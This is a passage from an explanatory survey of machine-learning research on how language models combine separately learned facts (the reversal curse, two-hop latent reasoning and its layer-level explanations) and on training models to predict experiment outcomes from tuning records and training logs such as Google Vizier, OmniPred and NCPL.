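A year earlier, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models fail at a much simpler inference. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each phrased in 30 ways, such as "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". For facts like this, with the description first, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For facts with the name first, the correct name was no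 more probable than a random one when the model was given the description.

Something similar seems to happen with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know what data GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. GPT-4 easily reverses a fact when it is in the prompt.

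The failure depends on how developers train the model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained with a different objective, reached about 80% accuracy on such a task, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and found that this greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

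The arithmetic models in *Connecting the Dots* could apply their rules backwards without such help. Treutlein and colleagues suggest this is because models can already invert simple arithmetic, whereas the link between a name and a description is arbitrary. Many machine-learning findings are also arbitrary links. Papers typically present a method before naming the problem it solves, so an engineer who starts with the problem and wants the method needs the link in reverse.

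### Two facts learned apart

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024, revised 2025) tested whether models could link two facts. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Working out where Russ's spouse was born takes two steps, called hops, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing. All the people and marriages were invented, so a model couldn't have memorised the answer.

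The researchers made 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with a chain of thought, so that the models could learn how to join facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. The researchers tested whether the models could answer the two-hop questions about those 243 pairs.

The researchers tried this with Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four answered well with a chain of thought but did no better than chance without one. Without it, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the right city no higher probability than a city from another question. The model trained on simulated experts had done better, but it had many more joined examples to learn from.

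Balesni and colleagues found three conditions in which models could join facts without a chain of thought:

- **The facts appeared in the same training document.** This may not involve two steps at all, because a model that sees Russ and Showing together can learn to associate them directly.
- **The facts appeared in the same prompt.** The model then managed some of the questions even with ten other pairs of facts mixed in.
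- **The model had learned one fact in pretraining.** The researchers taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, and asked who created that person's favourite language.

In the last case, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, but answered only about 20% of the joined questions. It knew enough facts to answer roughly three times as many. The result still shows that a model can join two facts silently, since the person was fictional and no shortcut existed. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) improves on this with a training method that stores a new fact in a form closer to how the model already represents the thing the fact refers to. The method raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy on the same kind of question from 11% to 41%, with a ceiling of 66%.

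### How many steps recent models manage

Later work found that models' success at combining facts varies greatly with what links them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used real facts but dropped questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the link was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

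*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with their reasoning switched off. Each question chained together one to six facts from Wikidata and counted only if the model knew every fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three of the main models tested, joined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time. With four or more facts, none of the three got above 12%. If each join succeeded independently 64% of the time, a model would get four-fact chains right about 26% of the time, so longer chains are harder than the two-fact results alone suggest.

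The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. They joined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time, even though Detkov and colleagues had replaced the names with invented ones and added 16 decoy chains. With six facts, Kimi succeeded only 29% of the time and the other two did no better than chance.

A model has to learn even how to combine facts given in its prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models of up to eight billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens (fragments of text). He gave them the birth years of three people, told them that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. The best models scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when he added 500 tokens of unrelated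 text. The models had only been pretrained, and Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning at that stage rather than later.

In informal tests with two dozen hand-written questions, OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could sometimes combine four or five facts without written reasoning, compared with perhaps two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed on some questions that a person who knew the facts could answer within two minutes. Astra's successes mean that the failures of 2023 and 2024 don't show that language models in general can't combine facts without written reasoning. But these tests used real facts, and outsiders can't check which of them appeared together in Astra's training data. Tests with invented facts are still the best evidence on whether models can combine facts from unrelated documents.

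### Why the second fact is out of reach

One explanation is that the model passes the layer where the second fact is stored before it has retrieved the first. A transformer processes a question through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only the output of the layers below it. Suppose Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10 and Russ's marriage in layer 20. The model then identifies Hay as the spouse only at layer 20, after the layer that could have supplied the birthplace.

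Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this idea by copying a model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one. That gave the model another chance to look up the second fact, and it correctly answered some questions it had previously got wrong.

The order of the layers can't be the whole problem, though. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so the models should have answered about half the questions. They also forced the right order by training only the lower layers on marriages and only higher layers on birthplaces. The model still failed, although this training also made it worse at recalling the separate facts, which weakens the test.

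They suggest instead that a model stores the linking name in the wrong form. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer. Finding Hay's birthplace requires using "Hay" to start a lookup, and the model's internal representation of the answer may not work for that.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for this in small transformers trained on made-up symbols. Their models learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had already served as the second step in other training questions. Seeing that fact only by itself was not enough, however long the training went on. The upper layers had learned from single facts only to pass on an answer that the lower layers had found.

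This might also explain why Balesni's model could use real facts about Scala but not invented facts about Hay. Pretraining text probably contains many sentences that refer to Scala indirectly and then use a fact about it, but nothing in the fine-tuning data used Hay's birthplace as a second step.

Both explanations suggest remedies. Zhang and Wang's team ran the same layers twice, feeding the result of the first pass into the second as ordinary input, and their models then answered the questions they had previously failed. GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops through its layers too, which may partly explain its better scores. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a simpler fix for artificial data, which is to add examples that map each linking name to itself. It also warns that such success can come from a memorised shortcut rather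 than two real steps.

Longer chains fit the step-by-step picture less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which each name in a chain first becomes readable in a model's internal state. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer appeared at around layer 4 on average, before the first linking name, which appeared at around layer 6. They think the model recalls many related facts at once and then selects among them. They saw no such reversal on two-step questions.

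Writing out the reasoning avoids both problems. Once the model has written "Hay", the name re-enters at the first layer as ordinary text, and every fact about Hay is available again.

### An optimizer that needs large batches

Suppose paper A shows that an optimizer, M, works only with large batches, and paper B shows that a type of computer cluster, H, doesn't have enough memory for large batches. Neither paper mentions the other. A developer fine-tunes a model on both, and an engineer then asks the model which optimizers to avoid on H.

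Judging by the experiment with invented facts, the model will do no better than chance if it has to answer at once. With a chain of thought, it should get as far as writing that H rules out large batches. The next step is from large batches to M, but paper A states that fact in the opposite direction, from M to large batches. Because of the reversal curse, the model may not recall M. It could get around this by listing all the optimizers it knows and checking what each one needs.

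The question of whether M will run on H is much easier to answer. Each name prompts the model to recall the relevant fact, and once it has written both facts down, the conflict is obvious. But an engineer who asks about that pair probably already suspects a problem.

If the training data instead includes a survey article that discusses M and H together, the model may be able to answer at once. If the limits of H are common knowledge from pretraining and only M is new, the result with fictional programmers suggests the model might name H as unsuitable for M perhaps one time in five. With both papers in the prompt, a good current model should nearly always find the conflict, provided it can pick out the relevant sentences from two long papers, which are much messier than the benchmark questions.

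Suppose that instead of paper A, the training data contained 5,000 run logs, each recording the batch size and final loss of one run with M. This is the situation in *Connecting the Dots*. After training on the logs, the model might state that M needs large batches, although this isn't written in any log. It would then know the same fact it could have read in paper A, but would still need written reasoning to connect that fact with the limits of H.

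### Joining in the weights and joining in writing

Training on the records seems more promising than reasoning about them for finding regularities that no one has noticed. A pattern that shows up only across thousands of noisy runs is hard to find in a few hundred runs in a prompt. Written reasoning may not help much if the relevant knowledge is a statistical tendency rather than a stated fact. It didn't help the models that Wen and colleagues asked to predict which research ideas would work.

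Undrawn conclusions are different because their premises are already in words. A model can recall the premises, write them down and derive the answer. Developers could then train a model on the conclusions it had written, to store them in its weights as ordinary facts. But someone first has to decide which facts to bring together. Ten thousand papers with one main finding each give about 50 million possible pairs of findings, most of them pointless. A model could have learned both halves of the cure in Patel's question and never state the cure, because it didn't join them in training and nobody has asked about that pair.

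## Google's database of tuning experiments

Google keeps one of the world's largest collections of tuning records, and its researchers have trained models on them to predict how experiments will turn out. The records come from Vizier, an internal service that finds good settings for other systems. Golovin, Solnik and colleagues (2017) described the service in *Google Vizier* as the tool that most of the company used for tuning.

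An engineer tuning an image classifier, for example, gives Vizier a list of settings and an allowed range for each. Vizier chooses a value for every setting, the engineer's program trains the classifier with those values and reports its accuracy, and Vizier uses the result to choose the next values. Each set of values with its result is a trial, and all the trials in one search make up a study. Most of the examples in the 2017 paper concern machine learning, but engineers have also used Vizier to choose font sizes for web pages and to improve a recipe for chocolate chip cookies.

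*OmniPred* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives order-of-magnitude counts for the database of over 70 million studies and 120 billion trials, from about 14,000 users. Someone who looked at one study a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 600 years to see them all. Each study has an owner and can have access permissions, so engineers presumably saw little beyond their own team's work. The records contain measured results for both good and bad settings, while published papers mostly leave out results for the bad ones.

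The counts overstate how much people did, though. They average about 5,000 studies per user, and some of the heaviest users were automatic software tests. Song and colleagues left out such users and kept only the first 1,000 trials of any study. The trials are also not a fair sample of the possible settings, because a search that works runs more and more of its trials near the best values it has found.

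Vizier was already reusing old studies in 2017. It fitted a statistical model to the oldest study in a series, a second model to the first model's errors on the next study, and so on. In a test on artificial problems with only six trials per study, this steadily improved the results over 30 studies. Reusing results can also go wrong. When bakers used Vizier to develop cookie recipes, they carried over results from small test batches, but the dough sat for longer in large-scale production, which made the recipes with cayenne pepper much spicier than expected.

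### Imitating the tuner and then improving on it

Most methods for learning from past tuning require every study to tune the same settings, which rules out nearly all of a database like Vizier's. In *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) avoided this restriction by writing each study as text. They describe their model, OptFormer, as the first text-based transformer for tuning. They trained the 250-million-parameter model on about 750,000 Vizier studies, averaging 300 trials each, and millions of generated studies of benchmark problems.

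OptFormer takes a description of the task and the trials so far, then predicts both the next settings and the result they will give. Predicting the settings means imitating the search algorithm that chose them, and on the generated studies the model learned to imitate seven algorithms. Chen and colleagues point out that imitation can at best match the original algorithm. The chess models had the same limit at temperature 1.

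The predicted results offer a way past that limit. The improved version of OptFormer draws 100 suggestions from its imitation of the algorithm, predicts how each would turn out, and tries the most promising. Chen and Song (2022) report in *OptFormer* that a version of this method beat Vizier's own algorithm on classic artificial problems and on tuning the learning rate of an image classifier. Dery, Friesen and colleagues (2022) found in *Multi-step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer* that the method also beat Vizier on problems from the company's database, and that simulating several trials ahead improved it modestly. Nobody could rerun the engineers' original systems, so the tests on database problems used a model fitted to the old results.

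This is some evidence that records of outcomes can improve a model more than records of choices can. But Vizier's algorithm started each of these problems without data from other studies, and the comparison included no engineers.

### How OmniPred turns a trial into text

OmniPred does only the second half of OptFormer's job. Given a description of one trial, it predicts the result. Song and colleagues write the settings as names and values, such as a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.5 and the name of an optimizer. After these come the study's title, the user's name, a description such as "spam detection", and the name of the quantity being measured. The model's answer is a sign, a few digits and a power of ten. For an accuracy of 72.5%, it should produce a plus sign, the digits 7, 2 and 5, and the exponent −1, which stand for

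725 × 10⁻¹ = 72.5.

A study with four settings and a study with forty can then go into the same training set without the conversion to equal-length lists of numbers that conventional methods require.

The model's 200 million parameters started at random values, with no pretraining on English, so "learning_rate" was initially a meaningless string to it. Anything it learned about learning rates must have come from the tuning records, whereas a fine-tuned chatbot might have learned it from a textbook. The training loss is also computed only on the result, so grammar and terminology don't dilute the training signal as they do in pretraining on papers.

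To make a prediction, the researchers draw 64 answers from the model and take the median. A single wrong exponent makes an answer ten times too large or too small, but a few such mistakes have little effect on the median. Using the mean instead raised the error on one group of studies from 0.15 to 0.23.

Those errors are fractions of the range of results in a study:

error = average of |predicted − actual| / (highest result − lowest result),

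with a maximum of 1. If the accuracies in a study run from 60% to 90%, an error of 0.15 means that predictions are off by 4.5 percentage points on average. If the results are spread evenly over the range, guessing the middle every time gives an error of 0.25, so a score in the twenties isn't impressive by itself.

### What pooling added

The main test used AutoML studies, in which an automated system chooses and tunes a model for a user's data. The researchers trained on 80% of each study's trials and tested on some of the rest. A model trained only on the study it was tested on had an error of about 0.20. Training on 26,300 studies together reduced the error to 0.19, and training on 540,000 reduced it to 0.15.

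The rest of the database seems to have added nothing. A model trained on all kinds of Vizier data and then fine-tuned on AutoML studies also reached an error of 0.15. The model appears to have learned nearly everything it could use on AutoML studies from AutoML studies themselves, though a model of this size may not have room for more. Pretraining on irrelevant data, in this case artificial mathematical functions, did harm. After the same fine-tuning, the error was 0.45, more than twice that of a model with no previous experience.

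Song and colleagues also measured how well the model ranked trials, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. On AutoML studies, pooling raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.73, while the best conventional method, a random forest, scored 0.57. The gain was much less clear on the data closest to machine-learning research, about 2,000 studies of how best to train standard networks. The pooled model scored 0.74 on these, and a method based on decision trees scored 0.71. The paper also lists a score of 0.81 for a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a result from the results of similar settings. But the Gaussian process scored only 0.15 on a related measure, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.

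To test whether the pooled model relied on the wording, the researchers replaced the names of settings and any values written in words with codes that differed from study to study. The labels then no longer showed that two studies were both tuning a learning rate, for example. The error rose to 0.44 with 26,300 studies and 0.43 with 540,000, so making the pool twenty times larger barely reduced it.

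The gain from pooling depends on shared names and descriptions. If the codes had only removed what the model could learn from one study about another, the error should have gone back to about 0.20, the score without pooling. Instead it more than doubled. The model apparently struggled to learn half a million unrelated problems at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the added error came from losing shared knowledge. It does suggest a practical problem with pooling records from several laboratories. If one laboratory calls a setting "lr" and another calls it "step_size", the model has to learn that they are the same thing before it can learn anything from the combined records.

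### A thousand later studies

A harder test used 1,000 studies that began after 31 March 2023, the date the researchers exported the training data. None of these studies were in the training data, though some came from users who were already in the database. Every method except one version of the pretrained model could learn from some of each new study's own trials.

| Method | Learned from other studies | Mean error |
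|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language model, no fine-tuning | Yes | 0.68 |
| Gaussian process | No | 0.42 |
| Decision trees or random forest | No | 0.32 |
| Same language model, trained from scratch | No | 0.28 |
| Small conventional neural network | No | 0.25 |
| Pretrained language model, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.21 |

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model did far worse than guessing the middle, probably because it predicts absolute numbers and a new study might measure anything from an accuracy to a cost in an unfamiliar unit. A prediction on the wrong scale gets the maximum error, however well the model has learned the effects of the settings. Fine-tuning corrects the scale, which makes the pretraining useful. Pretraining then cut the same language model's error by a quarter, to 16% below that of the best conventional method.

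None of the conventional methods could learn from other studies, so the comparison doesn't show whether a simpler way of pooling studies would have done as well. It left out the obvious candidate, Vizier's own method from 2017. The neural network also used the same standard settings throughout. Song and colleagues say they don't claim to replace the conventional methods where everyone has the same data.

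Pretraining also made results worse in a few studies, which the paper calls negative transfer. An engineer with a new study would not know in advance whether pretraining would hurt it.

### Why about fifty trials is best

On individual AutoML studies, the pooled model's advantage over the small neural network peaked at about 50 training trials and shrank with more.

Suppose an engineer begins tuning a new classifier with thirty settings. Before any trials, the pooled model may have learned that a very high learning rate usually ruins training, but it can't predict whether a good result on this task is 70% or 95%. After 50 trials it can roughly estimate that level, but the trials cover almost none of the possible combinations of settings. A model trained only on those 50 trials has little basis for predicting the rest, while the pooled model can use the results of similar settings on other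 tasks. After a thousand trials, many of them close to the best settings, the neural network can predict a new trial's result from similar trials on the same task, so data from other tasks matters less.

Human experience probably helps most in the same conditions, when there are some results but too few to be conclusive. At the largest scale, however, a laboratory may be able to afford only a handful of full training runs, far fewer than 50, and this model's advantage is smaller in that range.

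### Whose knowledge was it?

OmniPred is good evidence that learning from one set of experiments can help a model predict the results of another. The AutoML data came from tuning many users' tasks, so the model probably applied some of what it learned from one user's results to the tasks of others who had never seen those results. But a single type of automated system ran those experiments and used the same names for the same settings. Notes that a thousand engineers each kept in their own way would be a much harder test.

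The results on later studies are harder to interpret because each record included the user's name. Song and colleagues list engineers who regularly tune similar experiments as one source of transfer. If an engineer tunes the same advertising model every spring, the engineer and a model trained on last year's study will both have a head start on this year's. The researchers could have tested how much the model gained from other people's studies by removing each test user's earlier studies from the training data, but they report no such test. The improvement from 0.28 to 0.21 may therefore combine what users could have learned from colleagues with what they already knew.

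No human made predictions either, so there is no comparison with the best expert. An engineer who has tuned dozens of classifiers might also beat a small neural network trained on 50 trials of one classifier.

No one extracted a general rule from OmniPred either. Unlike the models in *Connecting the Dots*, it can output only a number, but someone could still look for rules by changing one setting at a time and watching how the prediction changes. Song and colleagues plotted such curves for artificial functions, where the right answer was known beforehand. Outsiders can't do the same for the real data, because Google has not released the trained models. Song and colleagues explain that people might be able to reconstruct private training data from them.

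Pooled tuning experiments can produce results that people can read. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) describes a learned list of optimizer settings that an engineer can try on a new problem without knowing anything about it. On a language model, the best entry clearly beat the standard settings, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate of the standard version. They warn that the short training time may have put that version's built-in learning-rate schedule at a disadvantage. The list doesn't show why its settings work, but other people can check and use it.

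### Larger systems and an open dataset

Google's researchers have since applied the same approach to Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in the company's data centres. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 60 million parameters, trained to predict how much useful work a cluster of machines would get out of its resources. Google's detailed simulator can already calculate this, but each answer takes between 1 and 18 hours. The model produces an estimate almost immediately from a text description of the cluster. Its rank correlation with the true results averaged 0.9 and reached 0.99 on some clusters.

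The paper reports a squared error 100 times lower than any method could achieve from the scheduler's settings alone. Most of that advantage comes from the text input, which also includes the time of day, the hardware and the running jobs, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether pooling data helps.

A separate experiment did vary the number of clusters in the training data. Adding more clusters made a negligible difference to the model's predictions on clusters already in its training data. It helped substantially on new clusters, once the model had trained on a few examples from each. With 512 examples from a new cluster, a pretrained model predicted about as well as it did on a familiar one, while a model without pretraining did worse with the same examples. Similarly, in OmniPred, other people's experiments mattered most when a study had little data of its own. Akhauri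 and colleagues also found that a model could train for too long on the old clusters, since versions saved earlier in training sometimes adapted better to new ones.

All of this work depends on data that only Google has. In May 2026, Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues released a public alternative, BBO-Pile, in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. They ran each of six search algorithms 30 times on each of 3,095 tasks, producing 557,100 searches of 100 trials each. To save computing time, they looked up results in existing tables or estimated them from the nearest recorded settings.

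Klein and colleagues trained models of up to 80 million parameters on these searches. The largest closely imitated the original algorithms on most tasks, including some with unfamiliar settings. As with OptFormer's plain imitation, they say the models cannot outperform the algorithms without another stage of training. By their fitted curve, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by less than 4%, a small gain that they attribute partly to repetition in the data.

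BBO-Pile lets outsiders study how a model learns to search, but it can't replace Vizier's records for studying pooled knowledge. Algorithms chose every trial, and two collections of benchmarks supply 91% of the tasks. The researchers also left task names and the wording of options out of their models' input text to stop the models from memorising them. OmniPred's gains had depended on that kind of wording.

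## Public logs of language-model training runs

Outsiders can't train a model on Google's tuning records, but a few language-model projects publish logs of their training runs. Zhang and colleagues, introduced in the first section, collected 3,225 of these logs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba, to predict a run's loss from its full settings. They call the result NCPL, short for neural configuration-to-performance scaling law.

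The logs come from two projects, Marin and StepLaw. Marin is a laboratory that develops language models in public. Its logs come from a comparison of optimizers, which found that new optimizers often looked impressive because researchers had tuned the standard one, AdamW, badly. These runs differ in many settings at once. StepLaw is a large search for good learning rates and batch sizes. Its runs differ only in learning rate, batch size, model size and the amount of training text.

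The projects also measure loss differently. Marin's target is the loss on a fixed collection of English web text, and StepLaw's is a smoothed training loss. The project label on each log lets NCPL learn a separate loss level for each project.

### Subtracting the effect of size

A run's loss depends heavily on the size of the model and the amount of training text, and a short formula already predicts that part fairly well. It is called the Chinchilla law, after a model that DeepMind built in 2022:

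L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term is the added loss from having a small model, and the third is the added loss from having too little text. The constants A, B, α and β determine how large these two terms are and how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

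With the constants that DeepMind published, a model with 300 million parameters and 6 billion training tokens should reach a loss of

1.69 + 406.4/(3 × 10⁸)^0.34 + 410.7/(6 × 10⁹)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.53 + 0.75 = 2.97.

The formula leaves out the learning rate, the optimizer and everything else, on the assumption that someone has chosen them well. Suppose two runs of this size end at 2.95 and 3.05. The formula predicts 2.97 for both, which leaves residuals of −0.02 and +0.08. Because both runs have the same size and data, the gap of 0.10 between them must come from the other settings or from noise. NCPL learns to predict the residual and adds it to the formula's prediction.

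Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that predicted the loss directly. On models larger than those in its training data, its average error was 0.150 for Marin and 0.099 for StepLaw, compared with 0.017 and 0.022 for NCPL. It still ranked the larger Marin runs almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.926 compared with 0.930. It had learned which runs would do better but not how far the loss falls as models grow, which NCPL gets mostly from a formula that people worked out.

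A residual also includes any error in the formula itself. For the largest StepLaw models, with about 1.07 billion parameters, both the formula and NCPL predicted too high a loss.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) had already pooled public results with formulas like this one, fitting more than 1,000 of them. It found that model families are often similar enough that one can predict a new model's loss from a single model with the same architecture, borrowing the remaining constants from other families. NCPL extends this to the settings that such formulas leave out.

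### From small models to larger ones

The training logs covered models with up to 430 million parameters. The harder test used larger models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters, whose runs took up to ten times as much computing power as any run in the training data. The table gives the average absolute error on these larger models and the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many small decision trees and does not use a language model.

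| Method | Marin: error | Marin: rank correlation | StepLaw: error | StepLaw: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCPL, fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0168 | 0.930 | 0.0223 | 0.984 |
| Same network, no pretraining | 0.0207 | 0.932 | 0.0225 | 0.988 |
| Network with 135 million parameters, no pretraining | 0.0266 | 0.942 | 0.0199 | 0.991 |
| XGBoost | 0.0325 | 0.923 | 0.0246 | 0.986 |
| Chinchilla law | 0.0240 | 0.767 | 0.0440 | 0.914 |
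| Chinchilla law, fitted to each optimizer | 0.0211 | 0.806 | – | – |

NCPL's error is 30% lower than the Chinchilla law's on Marin and 49% lower on StepLaw. However, the Chinchilla law is a weak baseline because it ignores most of the settings. Giving each optimizer its own version of the law reduces NCPL's advantage on Marin to 20%.

NCPL's advantage was much larger on held-out runs of models no bigger than those in its training data, where its error was about 80% lower than the formula's on Marin and 86% lower on StepLaw. Most of what it learned therefore helps within the range of the logs, but a laboratory would most want help beyond that range, where runs are too expensive to repeat.

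Zhang and colleagues also used NCPL to choose the learning rate and batch size, by predicting the loss for many combinations and picking the one with the lowest prediction. The choices were close to the true optimum and about as good as those from the StepLaw project's existing rule, a power law that gives the best values of both settings for a model.

NCPL tended to recommend too high a learning rate for the models furthest from its training data. The authors suspect that it was biased toward the higher rates used for small models. It also had little chance to learn what happens when the rate is far too high, because they had removed unstable runs and any run whose final loss was more than 0.3 above the best for its size and data. Such filtering makes the remaining losses easier to predict, but it also removes many examples of the mistakes an engineer would most want to avoid.

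### Did it learn from the logs or from earlier reading?

Before Qwen3 was trained on any logs, it was trained on a huge amount of text, probably including many papers about optimizers. If NCPL's accuracy comes from those papers, it is weak evidence of what a model can learn from pooled experiments.

On StepLaw, pretraining reduced the large network's error only from 0.0225 to 0.0223. A much smaller network without pretraining did better than the large one with or without it, and XGBoost was close behind. With only four quantities varying, an ordinary statistical method can find nearly everything the language model finds.

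On Marin, pretraining cut the error by about a fifth. Without pretraining, the same network barely beat the formula fitted to each optimizer. XGBoost did worse than the plain formula, perhaps because decision trees can't continue a trend beyond the largest models in their training data.

On Marin, however, all four methods that learned from the full settings had rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.94, well above either formula, and the small network without pretraining scored highest. The language model's pretraining therefore seems to add nothing when the goal is only to predict which of several runs will end with the lowest loss. The ability to rank runs must have come from the logs, since XGBoost had nothing else to learn from. These correlations are better evidence for the value of the logs than NCPL's headline error.

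Pretraining's contribution to the lower error on Marin is less clear. Qwen3 may have learned something about the named optimizers during pretraining, or its pretrained weights may just have been a better starting point for learning from a few thousand examples. Replacing the optimizers' names with arbitrary codes, as Google's researchers did with OmniPred, would help separate these explanations.

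The paper also does not compare training on both projects with training on one to see whether pooling helps, although its appendix does test the residual and the way the model reads numbers. NCPL may therefore have learned separate patterns from Marin and StepLaw and used the project's name to choose between them.

### Lion and weight decay

The paper's main example of a hidden pattern is the interaction between the optimizer and weight decay. AdamW and a newer optimizer, Lion, need different amounts of weight decay. Zhang and colleagues used NCPL to predict results for models larger than any in its training data, with 520 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. It correctly predicted that at weight decay of 0.4 or more, AdamW would get worse and Lion would get better.

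The usual explanation for the difference is simple. At each step, both optimizers change a weight w roughly as follows:

new w = (1 − ηλ) × w − η × u,

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and u is the change that the optimizer proposes. The weight shrinks by a fraction ηλ, so the strength of the decay depends on the product of the two settings. Lion's proposed changes are larger, so it usually needs a smaller learning rate. If AdamW works well with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the product is 0.0001. With Lion at η = 0.0002, someone who wants the same shrinkage has to raise λ to 0.5.

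The paper's results section describes this interaction as known and cites earlier papers, including the one that introduced Lion in 2023 and the optimizer comparison that produced the Marin logs. Two of NCPL's three authors also worked on that comparison, so the people who ran these experiments had noticed the pattern before NCPL learned it.

The example is a useful check on the model because the answer was already known. It also shows that NCPL can apply an interaction learned on small models to somewhat larger ones. But it isn't a case of a model knowing something that no researcher knew. Qwen3's training text could even have described the pattern, since the paper on Lion came out two years before Qwen3. If a network without pretraining made the same prediction, that would at least show that the pattern can be learned from the logs alone.

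A test for new knowledge would be easy to start. Someone could vary two settings at a time in NCPL's input, list the strongest interactions it predicts, discard those already in the literature and run experiments on the rest. The paper reports no such search and presents no finding as new to the whole field.

### When the model has never seen the sweep

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well various methods predict 682 public training runs. Each method received the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest. The paper's skill score is 0 for a method that repeats the last value it received and 1 for a perfect forecast.

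Zhao and colleagues tested NCPL among other methods. The released version could handle only 16 of the 300 pretraining and fine-tuning runs, because the logs of the others lacked some of the settings it requires. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) had warned on the released model's page, *NCPL-intermediate*, that it would probably need at least further fine-tuning to work outside Marin and StepLaw. Zhao and colleagues therefore retrained NCPL on their own collection and adapted it to use the start of the loss curve as well.

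They trained it twice, with and without other runs from the same sweeps as the test runs. A sweep is a set of runs that vary a few settings of one experiment. Two simpler methods that predict from past runs were tested the same way. The last row shows LC-PFN, a curve-fitting program that was trained on artificial curves and has no information about the experiment.

| Method | Skill with the test run's sweep in training | Skill without it |
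|---|---|---|
| Past runs with the most similar curves | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| NCPL, retrained | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Average shape of past runs | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.62 |

All three methods that use past runs beat LC-PFN when the training collection included runs from the same sweep as the test run, but lost to it otherwise. Forecasting can be very easy when such runs are included. In Marin's fine-tuning experiments, for example, all 100 test runs came from one sweep, as did 69 of the 71 comparable runs in the training collection. Copying the most similar curves gave nearly perfect forecasts when those 69 runs were included, but when they were removed, it did more than twice as badly as repeating the last value.

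NCPL's drop from 0.79 to 0.28 probably exaggerates the problem. Removing the related runs also took away most of its training data, and the adapted version trained far more briefly than the original. Chance differences between training runs affected the lower score too. Averaging over some of these differences gives about 0.37, which is still well below the score of a program that uses only the curve.

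The original test on larger models didn't address this problem. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, runs can belong to the same sweep even if they differ in model size, so many of the larger models in that test probably came from the same sweeps as the smaller ones. The test showed that NCPL can extend a study to larger models, but not that it can predict the results of a different team's study.

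### What past runs add for a new one

Other results from the same benchmark are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues trained a prediction model with 2 billion parameters on 918 logs, then tested it on 129 runs that new users published after the training. It scored 0.72, compared with 0.64 for LC-PFN. Records of other people's runs therefore seem to help predict new ones.

The best score on these runs, 0.76, came from ExtraTrees, another method built from decision trees. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each scored 0.74 without special training. As with StepLaw, the logs were useful even without a language model.

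The researchers also tried putting logs in the prompt instead of training a model on them. They searched a database of 1,726 past runs for the three with the most similar settings, excluding the test run's own sweep, and added those runs' full curves to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt. Adding the similar runs cut the model's error by 39% on average, compared with about 3% for three random runs, but it more than doubled the error on 11% to 16% of the questions. With the full database, 93% of the retrieved runs came from the same project as the test run. So most of the benefit came from a project's own history, which its engineers could also look up.

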